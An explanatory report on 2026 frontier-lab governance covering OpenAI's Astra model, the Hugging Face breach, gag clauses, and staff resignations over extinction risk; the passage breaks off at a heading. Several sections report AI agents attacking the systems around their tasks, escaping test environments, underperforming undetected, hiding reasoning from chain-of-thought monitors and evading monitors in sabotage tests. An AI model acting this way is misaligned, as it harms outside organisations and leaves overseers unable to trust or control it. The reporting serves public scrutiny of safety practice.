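In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI later conceded that it had focused its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

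The framework had a gap in the same place. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February, and at that level the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment". The run that went wrong was a test, and it is debatable whether that phrase covers test runs.

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards immediately, because it applies them to models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical as well as to those that already have. The company said it was isolating its test environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthening protection for the model's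 files. It set up monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new controls.

The table of thresholds contains a stricter rule, which says OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for a Critical model. The framework gives worked examples only for High models. Read literally, the rule required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had written the Critical standard, but OpenAI did not stop all development. In its account of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident. Smaller training runs were going ahead, while the largest planned run and a significant number of other workloads stayed on hold.

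OpenAI could say that the controls it imposed were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. It could also say that the duty to halt begins only when a model has crossed the threshold, and that it did not conclude that one had until 1 September. Neither answer is unreasonable. An outsider would need to see the written standard and its date to choose between these answers and the literal reading.

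Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required, and suggested that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to such a step over cyber risk. The framework clearly had some effect, and OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors. But the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident and came before OpenAI had raised the possibility that Astra was Critical, so it is hard to tell how much the company would have slowed down because of the framework alone.

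OpenAI also did not meet an expectation it stated in 2025, that it would update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it announced only that it would "evolve" the framework, a plan that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described as a rewrite. Two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the 2025 version. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release, along with incident response.

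### The evidence for releasing it

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then restarted the large training run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, and designated Astra Critical four days later. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The evidence for rating Astra Critical was strong. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave the model a browser's source code and no hints. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the Critical rating even though it could have cited Irregular's finding of no successful attack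 on a fully hardened target to argue for the lower one.

The evidence on safeguards is more mixed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests, up from 59% for Sol. The filters and monitors have to catch the other 8.5%. OpenAI also built "honeypots", tests designed to draw a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, as the agents had done at Hugging Face. Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

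Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that researchers had instructed the model to do these things, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in the company's alignment tests.

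Making a model's reasoning honest takes alignment research, which Leike thought OpenAI was neglecting and Adler thought no lab had finished. If later models get better at hiding what they are doing, OpenAI could follow every step of the framework and still approve a model that had passed its tests by deception.

### What happened to the Preparedness team

Ten days after the warning about Astra, news outlets were relaying a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. As relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock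 market listing.

OpenAI disputed the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) covered the company's claim that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

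The two accounts describe nearly the same organization chart, in which the specialists in each risk report to their own leaders and the team no longer has its previous head. One side calls this a disbanded team, and the other calls it a team with a different reporting line. Constantin notes that neither side disputes that the work is divided by subject.

The head of preparedness was responsible for seeing all the risks together, and the post had changed hands repeatedly before it disappeared. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of it in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had given it up by the spring of 2025. A spokesperson said at the time that preparedness work was already spread across multiple teams. The reported change of July 2026 may therefore have been less abrupt than the headlines suggested.

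Disbanding the team would not have violated the framework. The original 2023 version gave the Preparedness team the day-to-day technical work, but the current version assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board's committee, and none by name to a Preparedness team. OpenAI can therefore reorganize the people who do the testing without changing its public commitments.

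### Whether the work stopped

That August, the campaign group ControlAI stated the critics' conclusion in the title of a post, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*. OpenAI's own documents give little reason to disagree about superintelligence. Above the High level, the framework contains mainly an instruction to halt until someone has specified better safeguards, and on 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the framework provides.

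Preparedness work at OpenAI continued after the team's reported end. The tests behind the 7 August announcement took place after that, in the few days before the announcement. By 3 September the company had published results on all three tracked risks, including four biology tests for the Critical level, three of them new. It had also brought in Irregular and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation about Astra, and the leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Some of this work must have begun before the end of July, but OpenAI could not have rated a model Critical in September if it had stopped doing the work.

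Critics make a better argument when they say, as Constantin wrote, that no single team now has an overall view. Suppose a model falls just short of the High threshold in biology and is very good at hacking. The biology lead reports that the model couldn't help a novice make a pathogen, because the novice could never get the DNA past a supplier's screening software. The cyber lead tests the model against browsers and operating systems but doesn't think of DNA suppliers. Both reports are accurate, but neither covers a model that breaks into the supplier's system and switches off the screening. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group might notice, but the group relies on others' reports.

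OpenAI's history gives another reason for concern. It spread the Superalignment team's work across other groups in May 2024, and by August the new scientific leader of alignment had left and Kokotajlo counted 16 people where there had been 30. Early in 2026 it disbanded a Mission Alignment team of six or seven people, whose leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", as Data Phoenix reported. That case is a weak comparison because OpenAI described the team as a support function that explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so losing it would not have removed a safety test. Work without a dedicated team can fade for ordinary reasons. For example, a tester who now reports to a product-minded manager might spend a week helping with a launch, then a month, so that testing shrinks without anyone deciding to cut it.

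Staffing records would be better evidence of whether this is happening than system cards, which won't settle the question because a smaller staff can still produce a long document using automated tests. If 40 people worked on threshold testing in June 2026 and 38 did in December, the reorganization mostly changed names. If the number fell to 15, OpenAI would have to show that automation had made up the difference. It would also help to know who wrote the report on Astra's capabilities, whether that person could delay a launch, and whether the leadership has ever overruled the Safety Advisory Group.

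Employees can already get some of this information, because the framework allows any of them to request a summary of the committee's recommendation on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The outside assessors whom OpenAI agreed to admit in November may be able to ask for more.

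## Contracts and press rules that keep staff quiet at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

An OpenAI employee who reads the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on a model may be unable to tell the public about it. Frontier labs, like most technology companies, require staff to keep confidential information secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and warned that they could lose their shares if they refused. Google DeepMind put a similar promise, with no end date, into contracts for staff in Britain. These promises, along with less visible controls on publishing, affect what outsiders can conclude from an insider's words or silence.

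### OpenAI's exit papers

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as company equity that the employee came to own, or "vest," in stages over several years. Vested equity was therefore pay for work already done. In May 2024, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement containing non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Anyone who refused, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars and that the ban on criticism lasted for life.

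Companies often pay departing employees to promise not to criticize them publicly. A bank that lays off a manager, for example, might offer three months' extra salary for this promise, and the manager can refuse. OpenAI instead asked employees to sign in order to keep what they had already earned.

OpenAI also had less need to go to court than most employers would. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually sell them only when the company arranged a sale. Documents that Vox later obtained gave OpenAI broad power to cancel a former employee's equity or exclude that person from sales. Someone with $2 million in vested equity could therefore be unable to raise the deposit on a house. OpenAI could have used these powers to punish a critic without suing, and the critic would have had to sue to challenge the decision.

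OpenAI's agreement also forbade former employees to acknowledge that it existed. They could not even say that a contract kept them from commenting, which would have warned listeners not to read anything into their silence.

One separation letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign or lose their equity, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. That left little time to find a lawyer who could explain a complicated agreement covering most of a family's savings.

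### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later counted the departures from OpenAI's safety staff, left in April 2024 without signing the company's non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose his equity, which was worth nearly $2 million and, by his account, made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

His refusal makes it hard to argue that he was criticizing the company for money. It doesn't show whether he is right about AI, since many people have made sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Because he had not signed, he was also free to talk about the terms, unlike his former colleagues who had.

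Vox published its first report on 17 May, the week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Altman responded the next day. Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had been unaware of it. In a post, he called it one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running the company. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presents that post alongside Vox's findings.

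The second half of Altman's defense soon looked weaker, when Vox obtained company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI its powers over former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Chief executives sign many long documents, so Altman may not have noticed the passage, but somebody at OpenAI wrote the terms and others applied them repeatedly to departing employees.

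Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. This assurance applied to Kokotajlo. The company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize them. The non-disclosure obligations remained in force.

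### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to TIME, eleven were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, one a current employee and the other a former one. Six withheld their names. Kokotajlo signed the letter, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

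The signatories argued that while governments lack effective oversight, people inside the companies are among the few who can hold those companies to account. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

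Suppose a tester at a lab in 2024 found that a model could hide its intentions from the people monitoring it, and the lab released the model anyway. If no law required the lab to test for this, the tester would have no offense to report. A law written to expose lawbreaking would then help the tester less than it would help someone reporting a false expense claim, even though the problem the tester found might be far more dangerous.

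The letter asked the companies to make four commitments:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over AI risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent body with relevant expertise.
- They would support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
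- They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth is the most contentious. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and that people should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

Josh Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, still thought the letter was a serious mistake. He agreed that the field needed whistleblower protections and public debate, but argued on X that leaks from frontier labs could be dangerous even when the leaker meant well. He read the letter as allowing safety staff to disclose whatever they judged right. The signatories' condition that other routes must have failed partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't specify who decides that they have failed, and an angry employee may reach that conclusion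 sooner than a patient one.

OpenAI had gone a long way towards meeting the first commitment before the letter came out. On the second, it pointed to an anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, which VentureBeat noted included many existing board members. In October 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns. The signatories wanted a route to regulators and outside experts because a company hotline is of little use to someone who thinks the leadership is the problem. None of these changes came close to meeting the fourth commitment.

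### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years later a similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasts Liguori, who objected to what her employer was already doing, with the researchers who had left other labs because they feared that AI would turn on humanity.

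She gave the BBC an interview despite her contract. "In principle I'm not allowed to criticize Google for the duration of my life," she said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). She added that she does not consider talking about facts to be criticism.

That distinction is risky to rely on. A company would struggle to call "Google has a contract with the Pentagon" disparagement, because it is a fact. But Liguori also told the BBC that Google's military work made her ashamed to work there, which is criticism. Most people who quit on principle want to say both kinds of thing, and a nervous former employee would have to guess which sentences a lawyer might object to.

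Her interview led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts. On 3 November the Washington Post reported that some had found the same restriction. The newspaper had read one contract that banned criticism indefinitely, even after the employee left, according to *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), an account from the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Two current employees, who asked to stay anonymous, told the Post that such clauses made it harder to warn the public about AI.

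Dozens of staff joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal platform, where some posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Google has not disclosed how many people have the lifetime clause, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) points out. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that around 1,200 people work in the London office, where a vote on whether to recognize a union is forthcoming. The organizers Steinhorn interviewed mainly want a right to refuse certain military work, but a recognized union could also bargain over contract terms.

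Google answered that it does not apply the restriction to former employees. It also said it had recently removed the part of the contract for new hires that extended the ban beyond employment. "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The company says it has internal channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

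The staff want Google to remove the clause from their existing contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that those contracts had not changed.

It is unclear whether Google changed its policy or only described an existing one. Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, writes that Liguori's resignation brought about a U-turn, and reports that an executive told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. Google's statement to the Post, however, was about its existing practice. Either way, people who left in 2024 or 2025 and read their contracts would have had no reason to think they were free to speak.

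The assurance also doesn't help current employees. The new contracts lift the ban only after employment ends, so a current researcher who thinks a safety test was inadequate can complain internally but may not criticize Google in public.

### Why a clause deters when nobody enforces it

One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) also includes the remark. The clause's deterrent effect does not depend on Google's motive, which is hard to know, and old wording can survive in a contract because nobody has reviewed it.

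A former engineer who wants to publish a critical blog post might put the chance of Google suing her at only 1 in 50. If defending the case would cost her £200,000, the expected cost of publishing is £4,000, and in the worst case she loses her home. She gains very little, since most of the benefit goes to the public. Many sensible people would keep quiet, including some who expected to win in court. Liguori told openDemocracy that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". Breese puts the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at around $3.5 trillion.

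If a company has never enforced a clause, that is weak evidence that the clause had no effect, because the company has no reason to sue when former employees all obey it. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity may be true, but the threat to do so could still have kept almost everyone who received it quiet.

OpenAI's threat was stronger than DeepMind's because it put at risk a known sum that the company controlled, often most of what a person owned. Alphabet's shares trade publicly, so a DeepMind employee can sell vested stock and keep the cash, and Google would have to go to court to take money from a critic. British whistleblowing and contract law would determine whether a court upheld a lifetime ban on criticism. Unlike people bound by OpenAI's original terms, Liguori could evidently tell others about her clause.

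The employees are right to want more than an assurance. A later executive can reverse a policy announced at a staff meeting much more easily than a signed waiver. If Google never intends to use the clause against former staff, it would lose almost nothing by giving the clause up. Google could send each person a one-page letter of release, much as OpenAI did in 2024, instead of rewriting thousands of employment contracts, which might be slow.

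### Press rules and publication approval

A lab can also limit what the public hears without a special contract clause, because it decides which employees speak for it and which research it releases. In September 2026, The Decoder reported that, according to a former DeepMind press officer, the lab had once barred public discussion of the risk that AI could cause human extinction.

A press officer is well placed to know about such a rule, since applying it would be part of the job. But this is one person's recollection, and a written guideline or an email from the time would make it much stronger. If there was a ban, it no longer applied to DeepMind's leadership by May 2023, when Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The account is therefore evidence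 about an earlier period or about more junior staff.

If the account is accurate, an outsider who found no mention of extinction in DeepMind's earlier interviews might have concluded that the lab's researchers were not worried about it, when they may only have been following instructions.

Publication approval is harder to see than a contract. Researchers at a lab use the company's data and computers, so managers normally review their papers before release and can ask for changes, delay a paper or drop it. They often have good reasons, since review catches mistakes. But suppose an economist finds that companies using a chatbot hire 15% fewer junior bookkeepers. A reviewer asks for another six months of data, then suggests adding a section on new kinds of jobs, and by then the author has moved to another project. The paper has stalled without anyone forbidding it, and there is no contract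 for a reporter to obtain.

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. WIRED reported that he had concluded it was becoming difficult to publish high-quality research there. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Other people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on how AI might harm the economy.

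Kwon replied in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because the company puts the technology into the world, it should also build solutions to the problems it studies. OpenAI added that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. These claims are compatible with Cunningham's, since a larger team can still feel pressure over unwelcome results. A list of any papers OpenAI has delayed or declined to publish, with reasons, would help settle the matter.

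The dispute bears on whether anyone has a societal plan, because such a plan needs good evidence about jobs and wages, and the labs can see how millions of people use AI at work. If they publish encouraging findings more readily than worrying ones, governments will plan for a smaller problem than the labs have reason to expect.

DeepMind has also tightened its publication rules. Current and former researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that it had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and was reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' products. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind does not block papers about security weaknesses. The delay makes sense for a company in a commercial race, but outsiders may learn about a problem in a model six months after the lab does.

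### What the companies have reason to keep secret

Some of what these employees know should stay secret. A list of the prompts that get a model to explain how to make a pathogen would help a terrorist, and details of how a lab protects its model files would help someone steal them. Labs also hold customers' private data and personnel records. A rival could save months of work by learning how a lab trained its latest model. Even the Right to Warn letter accepted that staff should protect trade secrets.

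There are also arguments for press rules. A reporter may treat one engineer's opinion as the company's position, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to be careful about what its staff tell investors. Spider's Web notes that criticizing an employer does not make a worker impartial, and that the worker may misjudge a risk or not know the whole business context.

These reasons justify non-disclosure agreements and some review of publications, but they give much weaker support to a lifetime ban on criticism. A non-disclosure agreement already covers the pathogen prompts, the security plans and the training methods. A non-disparagement clause adds control over opinions, including those based entirely on public information. If an employee is mistaken, the company can publish a reply, and it has far more money and staff to do so than the employee has.

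A mutual promise of silence in a negotiated settlement is easier to defend. A manager and a company that have ended a bitter dispute may both prefer to stop discussing it, and the manager can ask for payment in return. OpenAI's standard exit papers and DeepMind's standard employment contracts were not settlements of that kind.

### What silence and vagueness can tell a reader

A clause that bans criticism but allows praise skews the public record in the lab's favor. Suppose five satisfied and five alarmed employees leave a lab. If all the satisfied ones post friendly farewells and the clause silences four of the alarmed ones, the public sees five compliments and one complaint. Satisfied staff also tend to say nothing in public, which skews the record the other way, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

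Contracts also make public criticism less specific and so harder to check. Hunter-Torricke, for example, would not break his non-disclosure agreement. Other critics withhold details by choice. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he never quotes private words without permission and describes private conversations as briefly as he can. He says this meant leaving out material that would have supported his case. He also tells readers to take into account that they cannot verify his descriptions, and the same caution applies to any former insider who cannot produce documents.

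When a critic says a contract prevents them from giving details, the company can test this by waiving the relevant terms, except for real secrets, and inviting the critic to publish. If the critic still publishes nothing, that is some evidence that the contract was not the obstacle. A refusal to waive the terms would be weaker evidence against the company, since the company might have other secrets to protect.

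OpenAI's release of its former staff in May 2024 partly tested how much the contracts had kept them from saying. Within two weeks, seven people had signed the Right to Warn letter by name, five of them from OpenAI. Two former OpenAI employees were among the six who signed anonymously, although they no longer had jobs there to lose. They may have had a mutual agreement that the release did not cover, worried about future employers, or wanted to keep friends who still worked at the company.

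## Jacob Coxon and the 2026 resignations over superintelligence

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Several other insiders joined him that month in warning of human extinction under their own names, two of them while still working at Anthropic.

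### What Coxon wrote

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said both were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. He expected AI systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. He also wrote that the people building them earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

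He then asked why these people keep building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to build it first. Coxon objected that a gamble of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the staff messaging app.

His proposals were milder than the accusation. He was optimistic about coordination and thought pacing agreements between American labs had become more feasible since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thought preventing a global race might take a more drastic step, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged researchers at the labs to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work. Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and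 unsure what to do next. The criticism applies to this post, which ends with an appeal to lab researchers and suggests no action for other readers.

Reports of the thread's reach differ mainly because the count kept rising. On 9 September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million. The next day, Fortune reported over 150 million and Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) reported 159 million. On 13 September, *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, reported 169 million, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic. X can count several views from the same person, so Huamani's figure of 100 million people overnight is probably too high.

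### His time at Anthropic

Coxon spent nearly all of his three years at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. TechSpot dates his move to July 2026, which would make it ten weeks at most, and paddo mentions critics who say six weeks. The discrepancy makes little difference to his testimony, because he was new by any of these accounts. A newcomer can quickly learn how colleagues talk about the risks, but can't say whether the company used to be more careful.

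He had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who interviewed him and described the conversation on a PBS program carried by TPT. So he was not hostile to the company when he joined, though he may have expected too much of it.

Anthropic employees' first shares vest after six months, and Coxon told Axios he left two months before that. He therefore gains nothing if alarming talk raises Anthropic's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI and could in principle profit by attacking Anthropic, but he attacked both companies, and a ban on improving models would also hurt OpenAI's value.

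### Forecasts of extinction

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon the same night. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks leads the company's work on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI on work that is too hard for them to check directly. He agreed that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). On 14 September, Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, also warned that AI could "kill all humans" and said that time to avoid this could be running out, according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

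These are all forecasts about AI, not disclosures of company plans. They also differ more than the headlines implied. Coxon wrote about what builders think *could* happen by the end of the decade, and someone who puts the chance at 1% could agree. Hubinger's figure supports Coxon's claim that colleagues take extinction seriously, but not his date, because it covers a longer period, to about 2036.

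The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. Many serious researchers put the figure far lower, and some at effectively zero.

Waiting until 2036 would do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of extinction by then at 0.1% and Hubinger puts it at 10%. If humanity survives, the skeptic will have given that outcome a probability of 99.9% and Hubinger 90%, so the result would favor the skeptic by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Readers have to judge such forecasts by the arguments behind them and by how well the same people predict nearer events, and a post on X contains little information about either.

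Insiders have an advantage as forecasters because they see models before the public does, but they can still get the timing badly wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

### What people at the labs believe

Coxon heard his colleagues talk about their beliefs, so his account is testimony that they can confirm or deny. Hubinger confirmed it, writing that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", and two of the company's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down, according to paddo.

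Most of the people who backed Coxon work on safety, though, and they may be more worried than their colleagues. Suppose 180 of a lab's 200 safety researchers fear extinction, as do 360 of its 1,800 other employees. Someone who heard only from the safety team would think 90% of the company shared that fear, when the actual figure is 27%. An anonymous survey of all staff, broken down by seniority and department, would show whether Coxon and Marks are right.

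The senior staff Marks describes may also worry more because they know more about unreleased models, or because people who were already worried joined early. Newton writes that Anthropic's sense of doom helps it attract talent, which supports the second explanation. Their fear would be evidence about the technology only if the first explanation is right.

Axios reported that skeptics dismiss the labs' warnings as hype and suspect the companies of wanting regulation that would favor the biggest of them. Axios replied that dozens of people inside the labs had sounded increasingly spooked over months of conversations, but conceded that warnings this vague are impossible to validate.

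Hubinger's past statements are a better answer to the charge that the warnings promote Anthropic's stock market listing. In a 2022 talk, he guessed that an AI that thought it could kill people would simply do so. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that Claude did not exist then and that the company was not yet worth $965 billion and heading for a listing. Hubinger's belief is therefore much older than the plan to list. A company can still profit from what its staff sincerely believe, but "we have no plan" would be a strange message to use to attract investors.

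### What the companies did or failed to do

Coxon alleged less about the companies' conduct than the phrase "gambling with our lives" suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. The Next Web similarly interpreted his thread as a charge that the safety work is real but inadequate given the pressure on it.

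Coxon came closest to describing an internal decision when he told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's staff overestimate how reckless or how close their rivals are, and plan around that error. A memo citing a rival's expected release as a reason to shorten testing would be strong evidence of this, but Coxon has not described one.

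Hubinger endorsed the thread in a reply that covered planning in more detail. "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," he wrote, adding that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. This statement about the technical plan reflects badly on his own department, since he leads the relevant research, and he was still employed there when he made it. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he did not say that it lacked procedures for handling a dangerous model.

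Joe Benton had managed the same work when he ran Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team. On 11 September, he explained on X why he had left two weeks earlier. He had therefore already gone when Coxon resigned, although paddo counts him among the current employees who backed the thread. Benton wrote that humanity might not survive the race to build machines much smarter than people, and that AI companies are "underinvesting in safety". The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) reported his post.

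A team manager knows how many people and how much computing power the team requested and received, so Benton is well placed to make the second claim. However, he made it about AI companies in general and gave no figures. Leike's complaint about OpenAI became easier to check once it could be compared with the promised 20% of computing power, but there is no such number yet for Benton's claim.

He also argued that a company could lose control of its systems, or go through an intelligence explosion, "without the public ever knowing". An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor. Benton wants more transparency and safeguards that do not depend on the companies, and he said he would work from outside to inform the public.

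The events of that summer partly support Benton. The public learned that Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations because Anthropic announced it. According to Newton, the company said on 9 September that it had hired METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. Benton wants outsiders involved, but Anthropic decided when METR came in and which events it would examine. He worries about a company that would rather not ask outsiders to investigate.

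### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, had also left publicly in February 2026, but his departure is only loosely related to the September warnings. He had been at the company for two years and led its Safeguards Research team. *Anthropic AI safety researcher says “world is in peril”* (Pring, 2026) reports that he posted his resignation letter on 9 February and said he might take a degree in poetry.

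The most quoted line in Sharma's letter is "the world is in peril". He went on to attribute the peril to a series of interconnected crises, not just to AI or bioweapons. Sharma wrote that human wisdom must grow as fast as our power to affect the world. He did not forecast a date for superintelligence or accuse Anthropic of racing towards it.

In one passage about the company, Sharma wrote that he and his colleagues had often struggled to let their values decide what they did, and he mentioned constant pressures "to set aside what matters most". *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns, Cites Existential Threat*, a post on the partisan blog armageddonprose, quotes these words but states that he meant pressure to drop safety concerns for a competitive edge. That may be correct, but it is the blogger's inference, because Sharma didn't specify the pressures in his letter.

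flyingpenguin's *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It* mocked the letter for offering no specifics and noted that Sharma had declined to comment to Forbes. The mockery is unkind, since a farewell letter to colleagues is not a legal complaint. But without an example of a value that gave way, the letter can't show that Anthropic weakened its safeguards. It is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt strain between the company's principles and its work, and not much more.

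### The public reaction

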